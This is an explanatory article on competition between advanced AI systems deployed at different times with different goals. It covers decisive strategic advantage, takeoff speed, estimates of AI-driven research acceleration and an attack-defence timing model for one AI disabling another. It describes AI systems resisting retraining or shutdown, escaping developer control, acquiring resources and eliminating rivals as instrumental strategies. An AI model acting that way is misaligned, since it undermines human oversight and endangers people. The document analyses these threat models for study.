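# Competition between AI systems deployed at different times with different goals

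## What does it mean for an AI system to have a lead, and why do different goals matter?

Research on the risks of advanced AI covers competition between highly capable systems that come into use one after another, each with its own goals. The main question is whether the earliest system can turn a head start into lasting control. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have worked on parts of this problem, mostly treating companies or countries as the competitors.

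Suppose a company deploys an AI system, A, in January that does research, writes software and manages money better than nearly all the people who do those jobs. After training, A's only ultimate goal is for as many mathematical theorems as possible to be proved. In July another company deploys B, a system of the same general kind, whose goal is for as many people as possible to live in good health. Neither goal is hostile or involves the other system. But proving theorems and curing diseases both require data centres, electricity and money, and A has had six months to collect them.

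A system's terminal goal is what it pursues for its own sake. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work frames most of this subject, calls this a "final goal." The system pursues anything else, including electricity, as a means. John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), points out that Bostrom supposes only that a superintelligent system *could* have final goals so stable and overriding that everything else it does serves them. That is a weaker claim than saying every advanced system will have such goals.

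Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a very capable system will not necessarily outgrow a goal as narrow as A's. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and his orthogonality thesis is that such skill can serve more or less any final goal. The thesis is about what is possible and doesn't address how hard it would be to give a system a goal of one's choosing. If the thesis holds, A and B need not come to agree as they grow more capable.

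### What a lead could win

A's head start matters because it could settle the competition permanently. A would then hold what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives his definition as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An agent that used such an advantage could form what Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls a singleton: a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A future under one dominant agent is called a unipolar outcome. That agent could be a democratic world republic as well as a machine or a tyrant, and many independent agents could still live under it.

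In a multipolar outcome, several agents hold power and none can remove the others. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) describes a version in which all the agents are AI systems with different goals, each has only part of the power over the world, and none can destroy or control another. This situation need only last for a significant time to meet Wu's definition.

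An actor that is able to stop its rivals may be unwilling to do so. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the early Cold War as the nearest precedent. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and both sides knew this wouldn't last long. Some senior officers argued for a preventive war, but Eisenhower was repelled by the expected deaths, and the chance passed. Pimpale therefore defines the term so that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own.

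A state held the lead in that case, and an AI system may not show the same restraint. Bostrom argues in his book that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to press such an advantage. As Wu relays the argument, human groups hold back because their aims are bounded, they are confused or uncertain, and they struggle to coordinate. A system whose goal is ever more theorems might have none of these limits. Wu finds this plausible but not certain, since a system with several objectives has more to weigh, and the plan it rates highest may not involve ruling anything.

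### Time ahead and capability ahead

Being deployed six months before B does not necessarily give A a six-month lead. If B is deployed in July and is already as capable as A is by then, A is ahead only in the money and hardware it has accumulated.

A's lead over B can be measured in time or in capability. The clock-time lead is how long B needs to reach A's current level. The capability gap is how much more A can do at a given moment. If *C*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) and *C*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) are the two systems' capabilities at time *t*, the clock-time lead is the *L* for which *C*<sub>B</sub>(*t* + *L*) = *C*<sub>A</sub>(*t*), and the capability gap is either the ratio *C*<sub>A</sub>(*t*)/*C*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) or the difference *C*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>B</sub>(*t*).

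The same lead in time can produce very different leads in capability. If B follows exactly the path A took, six months behind, A is about 1.4 times as capable as B when capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, compares this to two cars on an on-ramp. As both accelerate, the distance between them grows although the time between them stays the same.

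The capability gap, not the clock-time lead, bears on whether A could overpower B, but it is harder to measure because capability has no natural unit. A system that is 64 times as capable as another on one scale may be only twice as capable on a second scale that ranks systems in the same order, while the clock-time lead is the same on both. Any claim that one system is a certain number of times more capable than another therefore depends on how good the scale is.

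Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, could make takeoff fast. *Superintelligence 6*, the preceding part of Grace's guide, describes a crossover point at which the AI does much of the work of improving itself. After that, each improvement speeds up the next. In the textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, a fast takeoff means growth at a rising rate, so that capabilities might double in a month, then a week, then a day. Kokotajlo uses "soft takeoff" to mean roughly a repeat of the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

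### Why each system may see the other as an obstacle

Bostrom's second thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, instrumental convergence, is that some means are useful for almost any end, so agents with very different terminal goals will tend to pursue them. Computing power is one such means. With more of it, A proves more theorems and B finds more treatments, and neither goal has a point at which more stops helping. Their goals conflict because computing time that B uses is unavailable to A. Even a modest goal may not limit how much an agent uses. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and, after making them, keeps using spare resources to check the count, because another check is always slightly useful and uses up nothing else the agent cares about.

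Besides acquiring resources, A has reason to stay in operation and to stop anyone from changing its terminal goal, because it can expect more theorems in the future if a system with that goal is still working on them. This holds even if A places no value on its own existence. If B grew strong enough, it could switch A off or rewrite it, and might have grounds to, given how much electricity A uses. So B competes with A for resources and may also threaten its goal. Bostrom concludes that an agent like A would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats if it could. He adds that a late starter may have no room to expand if others have already secured the resources within reach.

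The argument from convergent means is most convincing for an agent with no serious rivals, but A and B are rivals. Bostrom acknowledges that once an agent must reckon with other powerful agents, strategic considerations complicate these reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands. Attacking B would use some of A's resources and may fail, and a deal may be better for A. He also describes a way to make deals hold, in which an agent rewrites its own final goals to include honouring its commitments and lets others verify the change. If B is an obstacle, A could remove it, buy it off or work around it, and the argument doesn't establish which A would choose.

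Most of the problem would go away if A and B shared a goal, in the sense that they ranked possible futures the same way. If B also wanted theorems proved, no matter who proved them, A would lose little when B acquired a data centre. Two systems that each want "my own continued operation" have goals with the same wording but want different futures, so they compete for resources as hard as systems whose stated goals differ.

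### Three kinds of later system

In the standard picture, B comes from a rival developer, so it has its own hardware, its own staff and a goal A had no part in shaping. A may not know that B exists until late. Wu argues that this counts against easy dominance, because a leader cannot disable a competitor that is developing in secret.

A successor is a later system that replaces A at the same developer. It inherits A's data centres, customers and permissions on the day of the switch, so A can lose all of these even if no competitor has caught up with it. But A may have helped build its successor. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) observed that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better replacement for itself. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

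A third party can also make a later system from an existing one. If A is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, someone can retrain a copy towards another goal within days. The copy starts at the level A had on release, so A's clock-time lead over it cannot be much more than the progress A has made since. The copy lacks A's hardware and accumulated money. Something similar happens when a developer sells access to modified versions of its system. Grace imagines a company that supplies its AI to many organisations, with each version altered to suit the buyer's goals. In a sense that AI has taken over the world, but the agents involved work for much of society.

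### Whose lead it is

Grace's example shows the difference between an AI program's total capability and its strategic advantage, which the literature often overlooks. All the copies of a program together could outperform the rest of humanity without the program having a strategic advantage, because different people control different copies and use them for different ends, so the copies don't act as one strategic unit. She calls this the usual outcome for technological developments.

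If A's developer dislikes the theorem-proving and retrains A in March to maximise profits, the developer keeps the lead over its rivals that it had in February, but that lead no longer serves the goal of proving theorems. A developer's lead belongs to its system only if the system controls the computing hardware it runs on and people cannot simply retrain it or switch it off.

Wu lists physical reasons to think that people will keep this control for some time. A developer can deny a system access to the internet or write prohibitions into its code, and a system still needs people to maintain and cool its machines, as well as a great deal of power. Wu estimates from published hardware counts that the 2016 version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, drew more than 164,000 watts, compared with about 20 for a human player. The comparison is old and concerns one program, and none of these dependencies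 is permanent. A system that could pay for its own electricity and hire people to maintain its machines under its direction would have reduced most of them.

The March retraining also shows that a system's name doesn't reliably identify the competitor. Bostrom suggests that software agents, which can copy themselves and swap parts, might be better told apart by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. On that view, A survives in a successor that still pursues theorems, and the retrained A is a later system with the same name.

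### From Good to Bostrom

Good raised a version of this question in 1962, when he imagined the first two such machines appearing in America and Russia. He feared that separate machines would come into conflict, and he wanted there eventually to be only one, under the United Nations. But he also thought the two might avoid fighting by holding a summit conference by satellite and deciding to connect themselves into a single machine. He guessed all this would happen in 1978. He did not ask whose goals the combined machine would have, which is the main problem for A and B.

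*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the better-known paper, appeared three years later. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Here Good describes a contest between one machine and its makers and no longer mentions rival machines.

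Pimpale traces the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good through the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised it in the 1990s, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought it might take days or hours. Yudkowsky also coined "pivotal act" for the use of a safe AI to halt every competing project. Bostrom wrote in his 2005 note that an agency with a decisive lead could use its technology to keep others from catching up. *Superintelligence* developed this into an argument whose conclusion depends on a variable.

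Bostrom, as Grace summarises his argument, compares the speed of takeoff with the gap between the leading project and the next. If takeoff lasts three weeks and the gap is six months, A finishes before B begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, a six-month gap is a twentieth of that time, and the two takeoffs overlap almost entirely. Even so, if progress accelerates throughout, a project that starts slightly behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Bostrom put typical gaps in past technology races at a few months to a few years, so a lead of that size would be decisive if takeoff lasted days or weeks, but probably not if it lasted decades. He also listed factors that would narrow or widen the gap, including the spread of ideas, regulation, and how easy it is to stay ahead once far enough ahead. His argument is about the lead a project has, and it applies to the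 AI system itself only if the system has escaped its project's control or the project has handed control to it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a dissent for Grace's guide. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its tools are good enough to make up for the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. The required jump shrinks as the budget grows, so a team spending a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold jump to reach the same output. A reader, diegocaleiro, objected that a team could dominate the world without outproducing it, and that overpowering its armies might be enough. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold jump would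 still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He granted that a small group could also pull ahead if different resources suddenly came to matter. For example, if AI research capacity became most of what counted, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent.

Later writers have mostly leaned toward Christiano's view on speed. Pimpale notes that the idea of a fast takeoff dates from a time when many expected AI to consist of explicit programs that could be rewritten quickly. Large language models need long training runs, which suggest that takeoff would take months to years at best. Several projects could then be taking off at once, with none far ahead. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo reports hearing people go further, saying that no project will ever win outright because others will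 always be close behind and will form coalitions against the leader. He disputed this, but then found an important flaw in one of his key arguments.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, describe the same split in views about rival states. One camp expects competitors to erode an early lead through imitation and investment, and is unsure only how long that will take. The other thinks AI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let a leader make its lead permanent.

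## Does a lead grow or shrink as AI improves faster?

Whether an early lead lasts depends partly on how strongly a system's current capability speeds up its further progress and on how much of that progress its rivals share. In the simplest case, A and B each improve only through their own efforts.

A common model of such growth is d*x*/d*t* = *k*·*x*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *x* is capability, *k* sets the pace, and *p* is how strongly the present level of capability feeds back into growth. When *p* = 1, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. When *p* is between 0 and 1, capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *x* reaches infinity on a definite date, which is called a mathematical blow-up. Real capability can't become infinite, so the equation must stop holding before that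 date.

Suppose B starts four months after A, at the same capability A started with, and follows the same growth law. A's lead in clock time then stays at four months, whatever the value of *p*. The ratio of A's capability to B's equals the factor by which A has grown in the past four months, because B now has the capability A had four months ago. This ratio rises or falls with A's percentage growth rate.

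| Growth law | When | A's capability divided by B's |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 12, 24 and 48 months after A's start | 2.25, 1.44 and 1.19 |
| *p* = 1, doubling every four months | at any time | 2 |
| *p* = 2 | 12, 4 and 1 months before A's blow-up | 1.33, 2 and 5 |

At *p* = 0.5, capability grows with the square of the time since each system started, so at month 12 A is (12/8)² = 2.25 times as capable as B. At *p* = 2, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before the blow-up. When A is one month from its blow-up, B is five months from its own, so A is five times as capable.

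The difference between the two systems can grow while the ratio shrinks. If *x* is the square of the number of months, A is 80 units ahead at month 12 and 368 units ahead at month 48, though its ratio to B has fallen almost to 1. The choice of scale also changes *p*, but not which side of 1 it is on. For example, measuring capability by *x*² instead of *x* changes the table's exponent of 2 to 1.5 and its exponent of 0.5 to 0.75.

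B may also improve faster than A did, for example because it runs on more hardware. At *p* = 1, if A doubles every four months and B every three, B makes up a twofold deficit in a year. At *p* = 2, catching up gets harder the longer B waits to speed up. To blow up no later than A, B needs a *k* one-third larger than A's if it speeds up twelve months before A's blow-up, and five times A's if it speeds up one month before.

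### When both systems share the progress

Real developers don't work in isolation. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains that his own 2019 argument was flawed because he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time.

In his model, projects discover ideas and choose whether to hoard each one or release it to everyone. Other projects can rediscover a hoarded idea. Each project progresses at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use, which is the growth law with *p* = 1. If every project hoards all its ideas, the projects behave like the two cars on the on-ramp, with ideas in place of distance.

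Kokotajlo then supposes that the leader finds only 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90 per cent from public research. He compares this to a strong wind that supplies 90 per cent of the front car's acceleration and pushes the car behind just as hard. The front car's lead in distance grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks a lot.

Suppose A holds 120 ideas that B lacks, and public research gives both of them 10 new ideas a month. B needs 12 months to have as many ideas as A has today. If public research runs ten times faster, B needs only 1.2 months. A still has its 120 extra ideas, but it would need 1,200 to be 12 months ahead again. A's proportional lead also shrinks as public ideas accumulate. With 120 public ideas, A can use twice as many ideas as B, but with 1,200 it can use only 10 per cent more. Kokotajlo concludes that, other things equal, keeping a three-year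 lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

A reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all. Kokotajlo said it might, and called his own model "a bit janky". He had assumed, not derived, that the time lead needed for domination gets shorter as progress speeds up. The lead in ideas could matter because one of 120 secret ideas might defeat all of B's defences, and B would then be vulnerable, however fast public research moved, until it found that idea or an answer to it. Another reader suggested that spying and leaks may not speed up as much as technology does, which would let the leader keep a larger share of its discoveries to itself. Kokotajlo agreed, but was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinkage.

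His projects are mostly companies, which now draw heavily on public research. An AI system that did its own research inside one developer's data centre would draw on it less. Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. So as A takes over its developer's research, progress may become faster and less shared. These two changes affect B's chances in opposite directions, and the net effect depends on the strength of A's own feedback loop.

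### The return to research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, study that loop for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI. They assume that AI does all of a developer's research, hardware stays fixed, and only software improves. Their central quantity, *r*, is the number of times software doubles each time the total research done to date doubles. Software doubles when it improves by as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same machines would be worth.

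They illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled its efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, they last three months and four and a half months, and progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts a month and a half, and if each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if it gets harder faster than the number of AI researchers grows.

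The dividing line is *r* = 1. If extra researchers never get in each other's way, the exponent in the growth law is 2 − 1/*r*, so an *r* of 0.7 gives *p* ≈ 0.57 and an *r* of 3 gives *p* ≈ 1.67. A fizzle can still be fast, since with an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

The best data are on image-recognition software, from a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The study's central estimate of *r* is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's estimates for related kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson's best guess is between 1 and 4.

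Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a lower figure. They start from 1.4 and double it, because better training methods make AI more capable as well as cheaper. Improvements made after training raise it to about 4. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because some past gains depended on ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because the easier discoveries will already have been made. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they give about a 60 per cent chance that progress would at first accelerate. Any one of these corrections is large enough to move a result of 1.2 to the other side of 1, so the estimate is weak evidence about whether the true value is above or below 1.

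Davidson and Houlden also allow for researchers duplicating each other's work, so doubling the number working in parallel raises the pace by only about 23 per cent. With their median values, the exponent *p* is 1.05, much closer to exponential growth than to the *p* = 2 in the table. A's ratio could still become enormous, because growth would be so fast. They think full automation would immediately make software progress about eight times faster than it has been recently, with a doubling roughly every 11 days. In their model, *r* then falls steadily, reaching zero at a ceiling about 44 doublings away.

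Suppose A fully automates its research four months before B does. Stepping through Davidson and Houlden's equations at these median values gives A software about 4,000 times better than B's when B reaches full automation. A's software is about 25 times better a year after A's start and only about twice as good after two years, although A stays four months ahead throughout. These ratios are in units of equivalent copies and do not mean that A is 4,000 times as intelligent. Davidson and Houlden would trust no more than the first digit of their results. The equations describe a developer's lead, but the system doing the research produces all of the growth, so the ratios would apply to A itself if it kept control of the hardware.

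### The dispute over compute

Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. If A runs huge numbers of copies of itself as researchers on a fixed stock of hardware, each copy has little compute for experiments.

Davidson and Houlden assume that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments, although each further increase in thinking helps less. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is 1. If it is below 1, fixed hardware caps the pace of research however many researchers there are. Nobody has measured this elasticity well. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report that two of them, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, with inconclusive results. Historical data is hard to use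 because software improved while compute was growing rapidly.

Better algorithms may also need large training runs to help much. Hans Gundlach and others, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. In the extreme case, algorithmic improvements beyond a certain point bring no benefit until there is enough compute to use them. If A and B had equal hardware, both would then stop at the same level despite A's better algorithms.

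Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so fixed hardware can run more of them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems that used less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also stop bad experiments early or concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as prompting. Human researchers told the AI 2027 forecasting project that they thought they would progress about 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of their compute. Eth and Davidson concede that better software may not allow more useful experiments, because small experiments may stop being informative about the best systems as those grow more capable, and larger ones would then be needed.

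Cunningham and colleagues offer another answer to Gundlach's finding. Developers have had reason to look for algorithms that suit ever larger training runs, because compute was growing. A system confined to fixed hardware would have reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs, and might find them. No one has tested this at anything near the required scale. If compute turns out to limit research, *p* is lower, so A's head start matters less and who obtains the hardware matters more.

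Training time could also slow AI progress, since each new generation can take months to train. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which developers use some of their software gains to shorten training, and the results hardly changed.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The Forethought estimates apply to a world in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration with no growth in staff or hardware. To answer this, they need the percentage change in the rate of algorithmic improvement that a 1 per cent change in the present quality of algorithms causes. This elasticity corresponds to *p* in the growth law, and an acceleration requires it to exceed 1.

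Part of that elasticity comes from old discoveries making new ones easier or harder to find. In established industries, this part alone is well below 1. The rest comes from better algorithms producing more capable AI, which then does more research. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Equal steps on the index are treated as equal ratios of capability, so a constant ratio between A and B would appear as a constant gap in points.

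They express the condition as three numbers whose product must exceed 1. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. The third number, the response of research effort to capability, must therefore be at least 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive models from Anthropic.

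The observed figure is about 9 per cent. In February 2025, AI had no clearly measurable effect on engineers' productivity. By spring 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that it made them four times as productive, and the best models had gained 16 points. Research productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points to meet the condition.

Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely an exaggeration, and research depends on compute as well as people's own work. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those figures, the same calculation gives only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

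On this evidence, *p* is currently below 1 for the software loop alone. AI still improves quickly because developers keep adding staff and chips, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This growth acts like Kokotajlo's wind. If its developer can buy them, a system deployed in July can run on July's chips without first repeating what the leader did in January.

The loop seems to be getting stronger, though. The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the latest points may add more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers in 64 per cent of a set of research decisions in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, though this doesn't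 show how much the research improved.

An experiment by METR gives some reason for caution. METR paid for AI agents to work on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while the returns to human labour diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about research in general. It is consistent, though, with the idea that agents soon exhaust the easy discoveries.

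These results don't contradict Forethought's forecast. AI now does part of the research, and as it takes over more, research effort should respond more strongly to capability. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. If that happens, they think developers with fairly small differences in technical skill could end up with large differences in capability and power.

### How a leader could stall

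The exponent *p* can change over time. Wu points out that capability might grow exponentially for a while and then only logarithmically, which would let later systems catch up. In Davidson and Houlden's model, growth must eventually slow because software has a ceiling, and this slowdown is why A's ratio over B falls from 4,000 to 2. They put the ceiling at 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the first system that can automate AI research, but admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

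A could also stall well short of any general limit. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of training than others, which would produce "growth spurts" followed by slowdowns. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use one unit of resources, and AI can improve only the second. If A makes the second step 100 times more efficient, the total falls only from 2 units to 1.01. If B has made it 10 times more efficient, B's total is 1.1. A is then ten times better than B at the second step but only about 9 per cent better overall, and it can't get much further ahead until it learns to improve the first. Some components also have low limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

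Fast progress might also stay narrow. If good data for broader skills is scarce, AI can improve quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code, without improving much at running a business. A could then accelerate for months at AI research without gaining on B in the abilities it would need to acquire money or defend itself. In the discussion under *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a reader suggested that each new capability brings a burst of easy progress and then levels off. If so, A and B could each be ahead in different fields.

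If A stopped at a limit on software in general, B can only draw level. B can overtake A if the limit applies only to A, for example because A's developer runs out of money or power, or a government halts its work. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In either case, a plateau helps B only if A has not already used its advantage. In the run at Davidson and Houlden's median values, A's software is at least 25 times better than B's for most of a year, and A could use its advantage during that time.

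## How much of a head start does the first system need to disable the second?

To disable B, A has to turn software 25 times better than B's into an attack that succeeds before B can protect itself. *The Polarity Problem* (2023), a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein from their fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, models this race. The Center's profile *Simon Goldstein* names a journal for another of their joint papers but none for this one, so it seems to have remained a draft.

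In the model, the lead belongs to the AI system itself. The model covers only systems that seek power and plan strategically. Such a system can attack or defend only once it is "released", meaning that it pursues its own goals autonomously. Its designers may release it on purpose or by accident, or it may escape on its own. The model measures the lead from the moment each system comes into existence, so A can be ahead of B before A is released.

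### The race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's Lag-Attack-Defense model has four durations. Takeoff time runs from when a system comes into existence until it is both released and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. This is a narrower sense of "takeoff" than usual, since a system can complete it without being far beyond human level. Lag time is the delay between the start of A's takeoff and the start of B's. Attack time is how long a system that has completed takeoff needs to plan and carry out an attack, and defence time is how long it needs to plan and carry out a defence. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place.

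Count the days from the start of A's takeoff. A's attack lands after the takeoff time plus the attack time. B's defence is ready after the lag, plus the takeoff time, plus the defence time. A wins if its total is smaller. Takeoff time appears in both totals and cancels, which leaves:

attack time < lag time + defence time

A therefore needs a head start longer than the attack time minus the defence time. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, A must be more than 27 days ahead. If a defence takes longer than an attack, any head start is enough. The condition favours A because B starts later and must still finish its defence before A finishes its attack.

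Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list eight assumptions behind this result. They later relax four: that A always attacks and B always defends, that each acts as soon as it can, that each knows which came first, and that there are only two systems. They keep the other four: that an attack works if and only if the rival's defence is unfinished, that there is only one round, that neither system knows the other's choice when making its own, and that the two can't avoid conflict by bargaining. Outside this list, they also assume that takeoff takes the same time for both systems, and they use one attack time and one defence time for both.

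### What the numbers give

Nobody knows how long any of this would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. Their simpler method uses only the probability that each of the three durations is the longest. A is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time alone exceeds the attack time, so B has a chance only if the attack takes longest. Someone who expects the lag to last months, and attacks and defences to take days, might give a probability of 0.90 to the lag being longest, 0.02 to the defence and 0.08 to the attack. The chance of a unipolar outcome is then at least 0.92, and it could be higher because A can win even when the attack takes longest. For example, A wins with a 30-day attack if the lag is 16 days and B then needs 15 days to build its defence.

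The second method gives each duration an average and a standard deviation, which measures how far the true value is likely to fall from the average. A's margin is the lag plus the defence time minus the attack time. If these three durations are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, the margin is also normally distributed. The first two rows of the table are Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's cases, and the other three apply the same formula to different values. The durations can be in days or any other unit of time.

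| Lag | Attack | Defence | A's average margin | Chance that A disables B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | +57 | almost 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | −12 | 0.003 |
| 27 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 39 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | +12 | 0.997 |
| 15 ± 10 | 30 ± 10 | 3 ± 1 | −12 | 0.20 |

In the second row, B's defence is ready on average 12 days before A's attack. The standard deviation of this margin is the square root of 3² + 3² + 1², or about 4.4 days. A wins only if the margin falls at least 2.75 standard deviations below its average, which happens about three times in a thousand. In the first row, the average margin favours A by 17 standard deviations.

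Another 24 days of lag takes A from almost certain failure to almost certain success. The change is this sharp only because the standard deviations are so small. If the estimates of the lag and the attack time could easily be off by ten days, A's chance in the shorter-lag case rises from 0.003 to 0.20 with the same averages. Real uncertainty is surely larger still, since nobody has seen an attack of this kind. The two cases show how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

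### Does the speed of takeoff matter?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that takeoff time makes no difference to the outcome. This follows only if both systems' takeoffs last equally long. If B completes its takeoff faster than A did, A's effective lead is the lag minus the time B saves.

Suppose B starts six months after A but, thanks to better chips or copied methods, needs 10 per cent less time to take off. If A's takeoff lasts three weeks, B saves only about two days. If it lasts five years, B saves six months and finishes at the same time as A, and if it lasts ten years, B finishes six months ahead. Slow takeoffs therefore give a faster follower more time to catch up, much as Bostrom argued. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the times might differ. They give the example of an "alignment tax", the idea that the constraints needed to align a system with human interests could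 make it slightly less capable than an unaligned one. They note that giving each system its own durations would be easy but would require guessing more numbers.

They also disagree with Bostrom about the shape of takeoff. He thought a takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up would widen the distance between projects and so help the leader. They reply that the shape doesn't change the lag, the attack time or the defence time. That holds if attack and defence times are fixed, but a system that improves quickly would keep improving while it prepared its attack.

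In the second row of the table, each system's working speed doubles every 11 days once its takeoff is complete, the pace Davidson and Houlden estimate for software just after AI fully automates research. A then does 30 days' worth of preparation in just under 17 days. B reaches the same starting point on day 15 and finishes its three-day defence late on day 17, after A has struck. With average values for every duration, A now wins, although Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein gave it almost no chance. But the calculation overstates A's advantage, because better software can't speed up every step. An attack that depends on hiring people or moving equipment would take nearly as long as before.

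One of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's safety proposals depends on the same effect. They suggest limiting the resources available to AI systems, because this would slow attacks and defences without changing the lag. In their example, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so A wins by a day. If scarcer resources make attacks and defences take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and B is ready after 126. The head start A needs rises from 50 days to 75. Conversely, if both systems worked ten times faster than in the original example, A would need a head start of only five days.

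Rapid growth in capability helps the first system when the lag is a fixed length of time, for example because the second system's developer started later. It helps less if faster progress also shortens the lag, as in Kokotajlo's model of shared research. If the lag, the attack time and the defence time all shrank by the same factor, the same system would still win.

The all-or-nothing rule about attacks matters here too. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a system with a finished defence is safe from a rival a thousand times more capable. Economists who study conflict usually let the chance of victory vary with the resources on each side, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two formulas of this kind that could replace their rule. If *C*<sub>A</sub> and *C*<sub>B</sub> are the amounts of compute that A and B spend on the conflict, A's chance of winning could be

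*C*<sub>A</sub><sup>*m*</sup> / (*C*<sub>A</sub><sup>*m*</sup> + *C*<sub>B</sub><sup>*m*</sup>)  or  1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*k*(*C*<sub>B</sub> − *C*<sub>A</sub>)</sup>)

where *m* and *k* set how decisive an advantage is. The first formula depends only on the ratio between the two sides, and the second only on the difference.

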